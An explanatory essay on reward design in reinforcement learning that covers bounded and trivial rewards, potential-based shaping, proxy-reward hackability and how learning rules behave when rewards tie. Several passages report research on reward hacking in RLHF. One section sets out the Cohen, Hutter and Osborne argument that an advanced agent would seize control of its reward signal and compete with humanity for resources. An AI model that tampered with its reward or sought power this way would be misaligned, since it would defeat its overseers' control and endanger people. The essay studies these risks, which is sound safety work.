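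Other rewards are bounded on only one side. The reward in *LongR* (2026), which trains models to reason over long documents, has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. Clipping it at −1 raised the overall score on a long-document benchmark from 36.23 to 36.98 per cent, with gains in all five subsets. This is a small improvement from a single comparison, but it suggests that the extreme negative rewards were not useful for training.

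If a model can earn up to 1 for each step of reasoning, it can increase its total reward by writing more steps, whether or not they help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes two remedies from 2024: capping the reward for a step, and limiting how much the reward can change from one step to the next. Both aim to stop models from earning reward through repetition and padding.

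The most direct test of boundedness comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They studied training on a reward model's scores, where the danger is reward hacking, meaning that the score goes up while the answers get worse. They recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, PAR, passes the difference between two scores through the logistic function:

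reward = 1/(1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

The reference score is the score of an answer the model gave before this training. The reward is the probability that the reward model assigns to the new answer being preferred to that one. If the new answer scores the same, the reward is 0.5. A lead of 2 points earns 0.88, a lead of 5 earns 0.993, and a lead of 10 earns almost exactly 1. Going from a lead of 5 to a lead of 10 adds less than 0.007, so there is little extra reward for the extreme scores where hacking is most likely.

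Fu and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters in several ways and had another language model compare its answers with those of the original. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change:

| Treatment of the score | Win rate after training (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Subtract the running average, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
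| Rescale from 0 to 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping did no better than leaving the score alone, which seems to contradict the recommendation. One possible reason is that the ceiling isn't fixed. As the model learns to inflate its scores, the running average rises and raises the ceiling. In a separate experiment, fixed ceilings on the raw score and a stronger KL penalty each reduced hacking.

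The explanation that Fu and colleagues offer concerns the critic, a second network that learns to predict the return. Very large rewards make the critic's target erratic, its errors then distort the estimated advantages, and the policy makes overly aggressive changes. They support this with a theorem that if the reward at each step is smaller than 1 in size, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With the discount factor they used, 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A simpler argument does better. PAR pays once, at the end of the answer, and a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. (A small KL penalty at each token adds to this.)

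The rest of the evidence fits the explanation fairly well. On a second dataset, training with the raw score eventually went wrong for three of four base models, and PAR prevented this. The fourth improved steadily with or without PAR. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. It also did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

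### Does a maximum reward make an agent easy to satisfy?

PAR's reward levels off, but this doesn't guarantee that an agent maximizing expected reward will stop putting in more effort. If the most it can get is 1 and it already expects 0.99, further effort could still raise its expected reward by up to 0.01.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that an agent with a bounded reward might still go to great lengths to secure it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still become more certain that there really are ten. Suppose the reward is 1 for ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and that a recount would raise the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999. An agent that maximises expected reward would recount, and then look for a better way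 to count.

Although the gain of 0.009 is small, a maximiser will choose the option that offers it unless another option has a higher average reward.

A ceiling on reward does change an agent's behaviour when effort is penalised. If the maximum is 1, an agent at 0.99 can gain at most 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 for further work would make it stop. The ceiling also makes the agent cautious. A drastic plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of ending with a reward of 0 is worse than staying at 0.99, however well it might otherwise turn out. An agent with unbounded rewards could prefer the same plan if the possible reward were large enough. The ceiling therefore removes the reason to gamble on unlikely, very large rewards, but the agent still has reason to look for safe ways to become more certain.

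In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for such ways on a very large scale. Cohen and Hutter retell the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, and from then on the agent aims to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

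The agent never finishes protecting the camera, because something could always damage it, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person. More energy can always reduce the risk a little further, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for all the available energy. Hutter and Legg had already noted that an agent in control of its rewards would give itself the maximum. Cohen and Hutter add that it would then have those rewards to defend.

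How strong this motive is depends on the discount factor. Suppose the camera shows a 1 at every step, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after each step that it breaks for good. The expected return is 1/(1 − 0.999γ):

| Discount factor | Expected return with the risk | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 10,000 |

Both agents receive rewards between 0 and 1. The short-sighted agent's expected value is already 98 per cent of the maximum, and it would not give up one step's reward to remove the risk. The far-sighted agent's expected value is only 9 per cent of the maximum. It would accept more than 2,000 steps without reward, while the risk continued, if the camera would be safe afterwards. An agent that looks far enough ahead can have an expected value far below the maximum, even if it has received the highest possible reward at every step so far.

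The argument needs several assumptions, which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. One is that the agent takes the camera hypothesis seriously. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards might not, since "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one about memory cells in a computer. He expects agents that work in the wider world to consider a broader range of theories. Another assumption is that the agent can run the experiment with the paper without giving up much reward. An agent with a short horizon would give up a larger share of the reward it cares about, so short-sightedness might prevent the problem, but Cohen doubts that developers will settle for short-sighted agents. A third is that an agent advanced enough to be dangerous could beat people in a contest over resources. Whether an agent near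 its maximum reward stays cautious depends on this assumption, because a bounded reward deters a takeover only while the takeover is riskier than leaving things as they are.

Some critics reject an earlier step, arguing that reward changes an agent during training but need not be what the trained agent wants, much as a monk may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still decline it. Cohen replies with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, work out where the reward comes from and act to get more. Cohen thinks this amounts to trying to maximise reward, and that an agent that has found the strategy useful in games would find it useful elsewhere.

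The example shows that a capable agent must learn from reward, but not what the agent will do when it can get the reward without succeeding. A player who wants to win and a player who wants points behave alike until they have a way to cheat. Whether training produces the second kind of player is an empirical question that we can't answer just by knowing the reward is limited.

An alternative to a maximiser is a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected reward reaches some threshold, so it can stop at 0.99. But that rule still allows the drastic option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and one action leads only to the first outcome while another keeps the other two available. Averaged over the six possible orders,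 the satisficer ends up with one of those two outcomes two thirds of the time, because having more options makes it more likely that one is good enough. A maximiser ends up with one of them exactly as often.

This assumes that every order of the outcomes is equally likely, which may not be true in training. Cohen and colleagues discuss another design, the quantilizer, which stays close to a trusted source of behaviour, such as human demonstrations, and favours the better actions within it. Cohen thinks it could avoid the problem but worries that it would limit how capable the agent can become.

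## When does a reward give the agent nothing to choose between?

Suppose the coin game paid a dollar for every guess, right or wrong. Always guessing "one" would earn a dollar a round, and so would always guessing "none" or mixing the guesses in any proportion. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a reward trivial. A reward is trivial if every policy has the same expected return:

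J(π) = J(π′) for all policies π and π′

A reward can be trivial even if the payments vary. If a hidden coin toss decided whether the player got a dollar or nothing, every policy would have an expected reward of 50 cents.

An equivalent condition is that every action has an advantage of zero in every situation the agent can reach. If some action had a positive advantage, the agent could raise its expected return by taking that action more often, so two policies would differ. The other direction follows from a formula for the gap between two policies:

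J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

The average is over runs in which the agent follows π′, and the advantages are those under π. If they are all zero, π and π′ have the same expected return, so checking the advantages under a single policy is enough. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) uses an optimal policy for this check. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task.) Every policy is optimal if and only if, in each situation the agent can reach, all available actions lead to the same expected return when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

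### Rewards that ignore the action

In a task that lasts one step, a reward that ignores the action is always trivial. In longer tasks it may not be, and some trivial rewards do depend on the action:

| Reward | Ignores the action? | Trivial? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in a warm room, 0 in a cold one | Yes | No, if the agent can change rooms |
| 1 per step until the agent finds the exit | Yes | No, if some routes are longer |
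| Change in a "potential" at each step | No | Yes |
| A certain 1, or an even chance of 0 or 2 | No | Yes |

Suppose a robot starts in the cold room. Its reward for the current step is 0 whether it stays or leaves, but leaving takes it to a room where it can earn 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of 1s is worth 10, so moving to the warm room and staying there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in the cold room forever is worth 0. The robot can therefore learn to move even though the reward at each step never depends on the action it takes at that step. Similarly, nearly every move in chess earns an immediate reward of 0 and matters only because of the positions it leads to.

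If someone locks the door between the rooms, the same reward becomes trivial. It also becomes trivial if γ is 0, because the robot then ignores everything after the current step. So whether a reward is trivial also depends on the environment and the discount factor.

Even a constant reward can teach an agent how long to take. In a maze with a two-step route and a five-step route to the exit, a reward of +1 a step gives totals of 2 for the short route and 5 for the long one, so the agent should take the long one. At −1 a step, the totals are −2 and −5, and the short route is better. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't change which route is better. With γ at 0.9, the totals at +1 a step are 1.9 and 4.1.

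A constant reward c gives the agent nothing to choose between if every run has the same length. The same is true if runs never end, since every policy then has a return of c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But if the agent can end a run early, a constant reward can affect what it learns. A designer can teach a robot to leave a maze quickly with a reward of −1 at every step, because shorter runs have higher returns. If falling into a pit also ends the run, and the pit is nearer than the exit, the same reward teaches the robot to jump in.

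In an example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), an agent has to ride a bicycle to a destination, and the designer adds a constant bonus for staying balanced. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles forever.

The bonus can have this effect even without any risk of falling. Arriving ends the run, so the rider gives up all later bonuses, which are worth c/(1 − γ) at that point. With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the prize for arriving must be more than 100 to make arriving better than circling. If it is exactly 100, the two are equally good.

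### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the exit. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the potentials are −2 at the start, −1 at place A, −3 at place B and 0 at the exit. A robot that receives only the extra rewards gets the following:

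| Route | Reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Start, A, exit | 1.1, 1 | 2 |
| Start, B, start, A, exit | −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 2 |
| Start, B, start, B, and so on forever | −0.7, 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, … | 2 |

At the start, stepping to A earns 1.1 and stepping to B costs 0.7, so the reward clearly depends on the action. The total is the same on every route because the potentials cancel. Over a run of T steps,

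[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each step adds the potential of the new situation, and the next step subtracts it. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is 2 here. If the run ends, no later step subtracts the last potential, so the final situation must have a potential of zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

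The endless route shows what happens when a robot tries to increase its return by going in circles. Each trip to B and back is worth −0.7 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.38. But the robot is then back at the start two steps later, so the 2 it can still collect from there counts for only 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The total is 2, the same as it could collect without the trip. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common statement on this point by noting that steps round a loop can earn reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

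The cyclist's bonus is also a form of potential-based shaping, as is any constant reward, as long as the run continues. If every situation except the destination has a potential of −100 and γ is 0.99, each step before the last earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. The destination has a potential of 0, so the last step must earn 100, which is the usual bonus of 1 plus 99, the prize of 100 discounted by one step.

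Trivial rewards are exactly the ones that a designer can safely add to any other reward. Adding a trivial reward changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A non-trivial reward changes at least one ranking, because adding it to a reward of zero creates preferences where there were none. Ng and colleagues proved that potential differences are the only additions guaranteed to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Jenner and colleagues extended this result to designers who have partial knowledge of the environment, such as that a robot on a grid cannot jump from one side to the other.

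Someone who knows all the environment's probabilities can add another kind of reward without changing how policies rank. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by a combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number and "S′-redistribution". S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. For instance, if a robot on ice slips left or right with equal probability, it might get 5 for slipping left and lose 5 for slipping right. Applied to a reward that is always zero, the theorem implies that a reward is trivial if and only if it is the sum of a potential difference and a term that averages zero for every action.

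Shaping can still affect learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a line of lava through a single gap. The agents could see only a few squares around them. They learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

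The deaths occurred because lava ends the run and so has a potential of zero, just like the goal. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned about 0.5 from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole run the shaping rewards add up to the same total either way, and only an agent that survives can collect the reward for the goal. But an agent at the start of training has not yet learned to expect those later rewards.

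Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus for moving closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Pacing between two neighbouring squares then gave about as much reward as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task.

### Equal averages

The case in the last row of the first table needs only one step. A certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 have the same average, so each has an advantage of zero. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between them, but a risk-averse agent takes the certain reward. So "trivial" means trivial for an agent that cares only about the average.

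Some trivial rewards leave even a risk-averse agent indifferent. The game that pays a dollar for every guess does this because all guesses have the same distribution of rewards. Potential-based shaping also does this when it is the only reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that it shifts the return of every run from a given starting point by the same amount, so those runs all have the same return. Payments that merely average zero don't leave a risk-averse agent indifferent, so a risk-averse robot would avoid the ice if it could.

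### What should an indifferent agent do?

When all options have the same expected utility, decision theory permits any of them and does not require the agent to choose at random. A player who gets a dollar for any guess would be equally right to roll a die each round or to guess "none" every time.

If an agent with a trivial reward behaves randomly, the randomness must come from something other than the objective, usually a rule for breaking ties. A program that picks the first tied option on its list will always guess "none" if "none" comes first. Learning algorithms break ties in their own ways, which their designers may not have intended.

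The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. According to Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, they said that people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take. Someone who takes one of several identical cans of soup doesn't prefer that can to the others, and so picks. An agent that could only choose would be unable to take either of two equally good options, like the donkey in the old story that starves between two equally good piles of hay.

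Tossing a coin does not get rid of picking. Jon Elster points out in the Tanner Lectures that someone must first match the options to heads and tails. They could settle that with another toss, but that toss would need its own matching, and at some stage somebody must simply pick. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, also distinguishes picking from formal lotteries, and argues that picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing.

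Random tie-breaking is harmless when the agent is truly indifferent, but people can also lack a preference because they cannot compare the options. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that someone who systematically randomises between such options can lose money through a chain of decisions, and can avoid this by selecting one deliberately. The agents with incomplete preferences discussed earlier face a similar danger. It does not arise with a trivial reward, because all policies can be compared by expected return and are exactly equal.

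A small change in reward can break an exact tie. If guessing "none" paid $1.01 and the other guesses paid $1, always guessing "none" would be the only best policy. Likewise, if a language model received the same reward for every answer, minus a small penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, the best policy would be to copy the reference model exactly.

### Environments that cannot tell agents apart

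Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. An environment that always returns the same observation and reward is very simple, so it can get a lot of weight even though every agent does equally well in it. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted to turn the measure into a practical test. They considered such environments a waste of testing time and proposed two requirements.

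The first condition is that an environment should be reward-sensitive. A deterministic environment is reward-sensitive within n actions if, whatever the agent has done so far, it has two possible continuations of the same length, at most n steps, that give different total rewards. This is a stronger condition than having a non-trivial reward. If an agent's first move decides whether it earns 1 or 0 at every later step, the reward is non-trivial, but the agent's later actions don't affect it. An irreversible mistake is acceptable, provided that the agent's actions still affect its rewards afterwards.

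Many board games fail this requirement. In draughts, a player can reach a position where every move loses against a good enough opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving points for lasting longer, so that losing in 45 moves scores higher than losing in 25.

Some environments that meet the definition still barely distinguish between agents. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move between two squares, earning 1 for each move to the right and −1 for each move to the left. At every point, moving and staying give different rewards, so the environment is reward-sensitive within one action. But the rewards are potential differences without discounting, so they cancel out over successive moves, and an agent that starts on the left always has a total of 0 or 1. After 1,000 steps, the average rewards of any two such agents differ by at most 0.001.

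The second requirement is that the environment be balanced, meaning that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an agent acting at random has an expected total of 0. If all rewards are positive, even a random agent's total keeps growing, so a high total may show only that the test was long. In a balanced environment, a positive score means the agent did better than chance.

One of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples has three buttons, each next to a cell. One cell contains a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the button next to the white ball earns 1, the black ball −1 and the empty cell 0. The balls appear in one of four arrangements with equal probability:

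| Arrangement | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| White, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that presses buttons at random averages a reward of 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2 without looking at the balls, and one that looks can get 1 every time. An environment that always gave a reward of 0 would also be balanced, so the test needs both requirements.

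### When can a substitute reward never mislead?

Trivial rewards also appear in a theorem about proxies, the rewards that designers use as substitutes for what they really want. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected return from the first and lowers the expected return from the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

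Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward includes only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the two rewards are unhackable, because any improvement in the proxy is worth at least 1 to the owner and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1.

This protection disappears if the robot can randomise:

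| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic 90 per cent of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first policy now scores 0.1 higher on the proxy, although the second is worth 0.9 more to the owner. By randomising, the robot can make the difference in the proxy arbitrarily small while the kitchen is still worth 1 to the owner.

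Skalse and colleagues proved that in every finite environment where the agent can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract gives the condition as one of them being constant. This omits the case where both rank all policies identically, as well as trivial rewards that aren't constant, such as those used in potential-based shaping.

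The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. Let N(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in situation s, with later times counting for less. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × N(s, a)

Each policy is a point with the numbers N(s, a) as its coordinates, and policies with the same expected return lie on a flat surface. In the cleaning example, suppose the robot never cleans the bedroom, and let x be how often it cleans the attic and k how often it cleans the kitchen. The proxy is constant along lines of constant x, and the owner's value is constant along lines of constant x + k. Because these lines cross, the robot can start from a policy near the middle of the range and increase x a little while reducing k by more, which raises the proxy and lowers the owner's value.

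Stochastic policies fill the space around such a point, so the agent can make a small move in any direction. Some move will be harmful unless the two sets of surfaces are parallel and both returns rise in the same direction, which makes the rankings identical. A trivial reward is the exception because its expected return is the same for every policy, so no policy can exploit a trivial proxy or improve its return.

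Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not help, because they still leave room for small moves in every direction. With a finite list of policies, such as those that never randomise, there are always some non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards that rank the policies differently, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values. They also say their definition may be too strict, since it counts every disagreement between two rewards, even those that are unlikely to come up in training. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable just because the robot could in principle solve climate change instead and score badly on dishes.

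## How do learning algorithms behave when every action pays the same?

Suppose again that every guess in the coin game pays a dollar. The objective then favours no guess over another, but a learning algorithm has access only to individual rewards, not to the objective. Many algorithms make a guess more likely after it earns a dollar. Some algorithms end up making the same guess forever, some settle on a mixture of guesses, some keep changing their probabilities indefinitely, and some never change them.

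### The gradient is zero but the updates are not

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters θ to raise expected return. In a task with one step, let r(a) be the average reward for action a. Then

J = Σ π(a) × r(a)

The parameters affect only the probabilities, so the gradient is Σ r(a) × ∇π(a). The agent can't compute this sum, because it doesn't know the average reward of every action. The way round this is to notice that the gradient of ln π(a) is ∇π(a)/π(a), which gives

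∇J = Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇ln π(a) = E[r × ∇ln π(a)]

This is an average over the agent's own actions, so a single action and its reward give an estimate of it that is right on average. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the REINFORCE algorithm, which uses this estimate. The agent takes action a, receives reward r, and changes its parameters by η × r × ∇ln π(a), where η is the learning rate.

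If every action pays c, the gradient is

∇J = c × Σ ∇π(a) = c × ∇(Σ π(a)) = c × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes must cancel. The same argument works for longer runs, with the probability of a whole run in place of π(a).

The individual updates do not vanish. Suppose the policy is a softmax, which gives each action a number θ(a), its preference, and makes π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)). After the agent takes action a, REINFORCE makes these changes:

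chosen action: θ(a) increases by η × r × (1 − π(a))

every other action b: θ(b) decreases by η × r × π(b)

Take the mixed policy that guesses "one" with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.2 each. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the preferences change as follows:

| Guess made | Probability | Change for "one" | Change for "none" | Change for "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
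| "One" | 0.6 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| "None" | 0.2 | −0.06 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| "Two" | 0.2 | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever guess the player makes becomes more likely. If the player guesses "one", for example, its probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.614. The change averages to zero only because common guesses often gain a little and rare guesses occasionally gain a lot. A single player experiences just one sequence of guesses, not this average.

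### Subtracting a baseline

REINFORCE allows the agent to subtract a baseline b from the reward before the update:

change in θ = η × (r − b) × ∇ln π(a)

Williams proved that this leaves the average update unchanged, provided b doesn't depend on the action just taken. The proof is the calculation above with b in place of c, because subtracting a baseline amounts to adding a constant reward.

If every guess earns a reward of exactly 1 and the baseline is also 1, every update is zero and the policy doesn't change. This is the only case in which a policy gradient algorithm learns nothing from a reward that doesn't depend on the action.

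A learner does not usually know the right baseline in advance, so Williams suggests using a running average of past rewards. Suppose this baseline b starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If the reward r is always 1, the difference r − b is 1 in the first round, then 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These differences add up to 10, so all the agent's updates together have the same total weight as ten rounds without a baseline. The policy shifts a little in a random direction early on and then almost stops changing.

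Random rewards keep changing the player's policy even when every guess has the same expected reward. If a hidden coin toss decides whether the player gets $2 or nothing, subtracting a baseline of $1 always leaves +1 or −1. About half the guesses become more likely and the rest less likely, regardless of what was guessed. The average update is zero, but no fixed baseline can stop these random changes.

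### Cross's rule ends in one action

The economist John Cross proposed an even simpler rule in 1973, adapting a theory of animal learning by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller. It has the same form as the softmax update, except that it changes the probabilities themselves:

chosen action: π(a) increases by α × r × (1 − π(a))

every other action b: π(b) decreases by α × r × π(b)

Suppose there are two actions that always pay 1, the step size α is 0.1, and the agent starts by choosing the first action with probability 0.7. If it chooses the first action, the probability rises to 0.73. If it chooses the second, the probability falls to 0.63. The average is

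0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.7

so the rule has no tendency to move in either direction. Even so, the agent almost certainly ends up always choosing the same action. To see why, write p for the probability of the first action and follow p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the policy is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. The average of p stays the same after one round, but the average of p² rises by α²p(1 − p), because p has moved by a random amount. Therefore

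average of new p(1 − p) = (1 − α²) × old p(1 − p)

When α is 0.1, the average shrinks by 1 per cent every round. After 1,000 rounds it is about 0.00001, so more than 99.9 per cent of agents choose one of the two actions at least 99 per cent of the time.

In the limit p is either 1 or 0, and its average is still 0.7, so it must be 1 with probability 0.7. The probability that an agent settles on an action therefore equals that action's starting probability. About 4 per cent of agents lock in immediately, choosing the first action in the first round and never choosing anything else.

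*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, by Börgers and Sarin, compares a version of Bush and Mosteller's theory with biological evolution and gives conditions under which learning follows the replicator equation in the continuous-time limit. In that equation, an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average payoff, so if all payoffs are equal, nothing changes. This prediction is approximately right for a limited time, which is longer when the steps are smaller. With α at 0.1, the average of p(1 − p) halves in about 69 rounds, and with α at 0.01 it takes about 6,900. For any fixed step size, however, the prediction eventually fails because the learner settles on one of the two actions, with odds of 70 to 30 in both cases.

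Williams discusses the same rule, for rewards of 1 and 0, under the name linear reward-inaction, and points out that the agent has some chance of locking in on the worse action even though the average movement is always towards the better one. This happens because of the same randomness that decides between actions with equal rewards.

### Urns settle on a random mixture

Another rule from economics, by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, makes each step smaller than the last. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, describes it with an urn of coloured balls, with a different colour for each action. The agent draws a ball at random, takes the action of that colour, puts the ball back and adds a number of balls of the same colour equal to the reward.

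The urn starts with seven red balls and three black ones, so the probability of red is again 0.7. If every action pays 1, each draw adds one ball of the color drawn, and the probability of red becomes 8/11 after a red draw and 7/11 after a black one. The average is still 0.7. But the urn now holds 11 balls, so the next ball added changes the probability slightly less, and after 1,000 rounds one more ball hardly changes it.

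The mathematician George Pólya used this urn to model the spread of disease. The main result, given in Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, is that the proportion of red balls converges to a random limit. This limit has a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

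With seven red balls and three black ones, the limit has an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. About 9 per cent of agents end up choosing black more often than red. The calculation used for Cross's rule also shows why p does not converge to 0 or 1 in the urn. The average of p(1 − p) shrinks by 1/11², or 0.8 per cent, in the first round, by 1/12² in the second, and so on. Over infinitely many rounds these losses total only about 9 per cent, whereas Cross's rule loses 1 per cent in every round.

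After enough rounds, one of these agents appears to have a stable preference. Draws from Pólya's urn have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked from the beta distribution at the start. An agent that settles at 85 per cent red behaves just like one built to choose red 85 per cent of the time, although red has never given more reward than black. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept that the limit is random. Economists who rediscovered the phenomenon called it lock-in.

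The size of the reward matters even though it is the same for both actions. If every action gives a reward of 10 instead of 1, the first draw changes the urn from 7 and 3 to either 17 and 3 or 7 and 13. The standard deviation of the limit rises from 0.14 to 0.32, and many agents end up near one extreme or the other.

The urn also reacts to risk. Aletti, May and Secchi (2013), in *A Central Limit Theorem, and related results*, studied urns in which the number of added balls is random. If the two colours have the same positive average, the limit is random and no single value has a positive probability, so the agent never becomes certain of either action. This covers the choice between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, which an agent that maximises expected reward regards as equal. But the two are not treated quite alike. Starting with one ball of each colour, the certain action's average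 share after one round is

½ × 2/3 + ¼ × 1/2 + ¼ × 1/4 = 0.52

The gamble's share falls slightly on average because adding two balls raises it by less than twice as much as adding one. Cross's rule doesn't have this bias because it changes the probabilities in proportion to the reward.

When the average rewards differ, the better colour's share of the urn approaches 100% with probability 1. The shrinking steps therefore avoid the permanent mistakes that Cross's rule can make, but they also make learning slower and slower.

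### Softmax policies never settle

The softmax update looks like Cross's rule, but it changes preferences instead of probabilities, which leads to a different outcome. With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on the gap d between the preferences, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). At p = 0.7, with a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, d rises by 0.06 with probability 0.7 and falls by 0.14 with probability 0.3. The average change in d is zero for this and every other value of p.

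According to a theorem about random processes, if a quantity changes by a limited amount in each round, and by zero on average whatever has happened so far, then it almost certainly either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. Here d can't converge, because the updates don't shrink while d is near any finite value. It must therefore swing, so the agent comes as close as you like to always choosing the first action, later comes as close as you like to always choosing the second, and repeats this forever.

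These swings are very slow. Near p = 1 an ordinary update is tiny, and the agent rarely takes the other action. A standard approximation for small steps suggests that an agent starting at p = 0.7 needs about 6,000 rounds on average to first reach a 99 per cent probability of choosing one of the actions, and about 52,000 to reach 99.9 per cent. As the swings grow, the agent spends more of its time close to one extreme. Anyone who stopped the training late would probably find an agent that almost always took the same action, and might conclude that it had learned something.

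In *Small steps no more*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) proved that a softmax policy trained in this way converges to the best action with probability 1, whatever the constant learning rate. This corrects Williams, who expected that a simple two-action learner would sometimes get stuck on the worse action if rewards were always positive and there was no baseline. The theorem assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, so it doesn't apply to ties, but one step of the proof does. That step, which doesn't compare the actions' rewards, shows that the agent chooses at least two actions infinitely often. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a similar result for policies in which actions share parameters.

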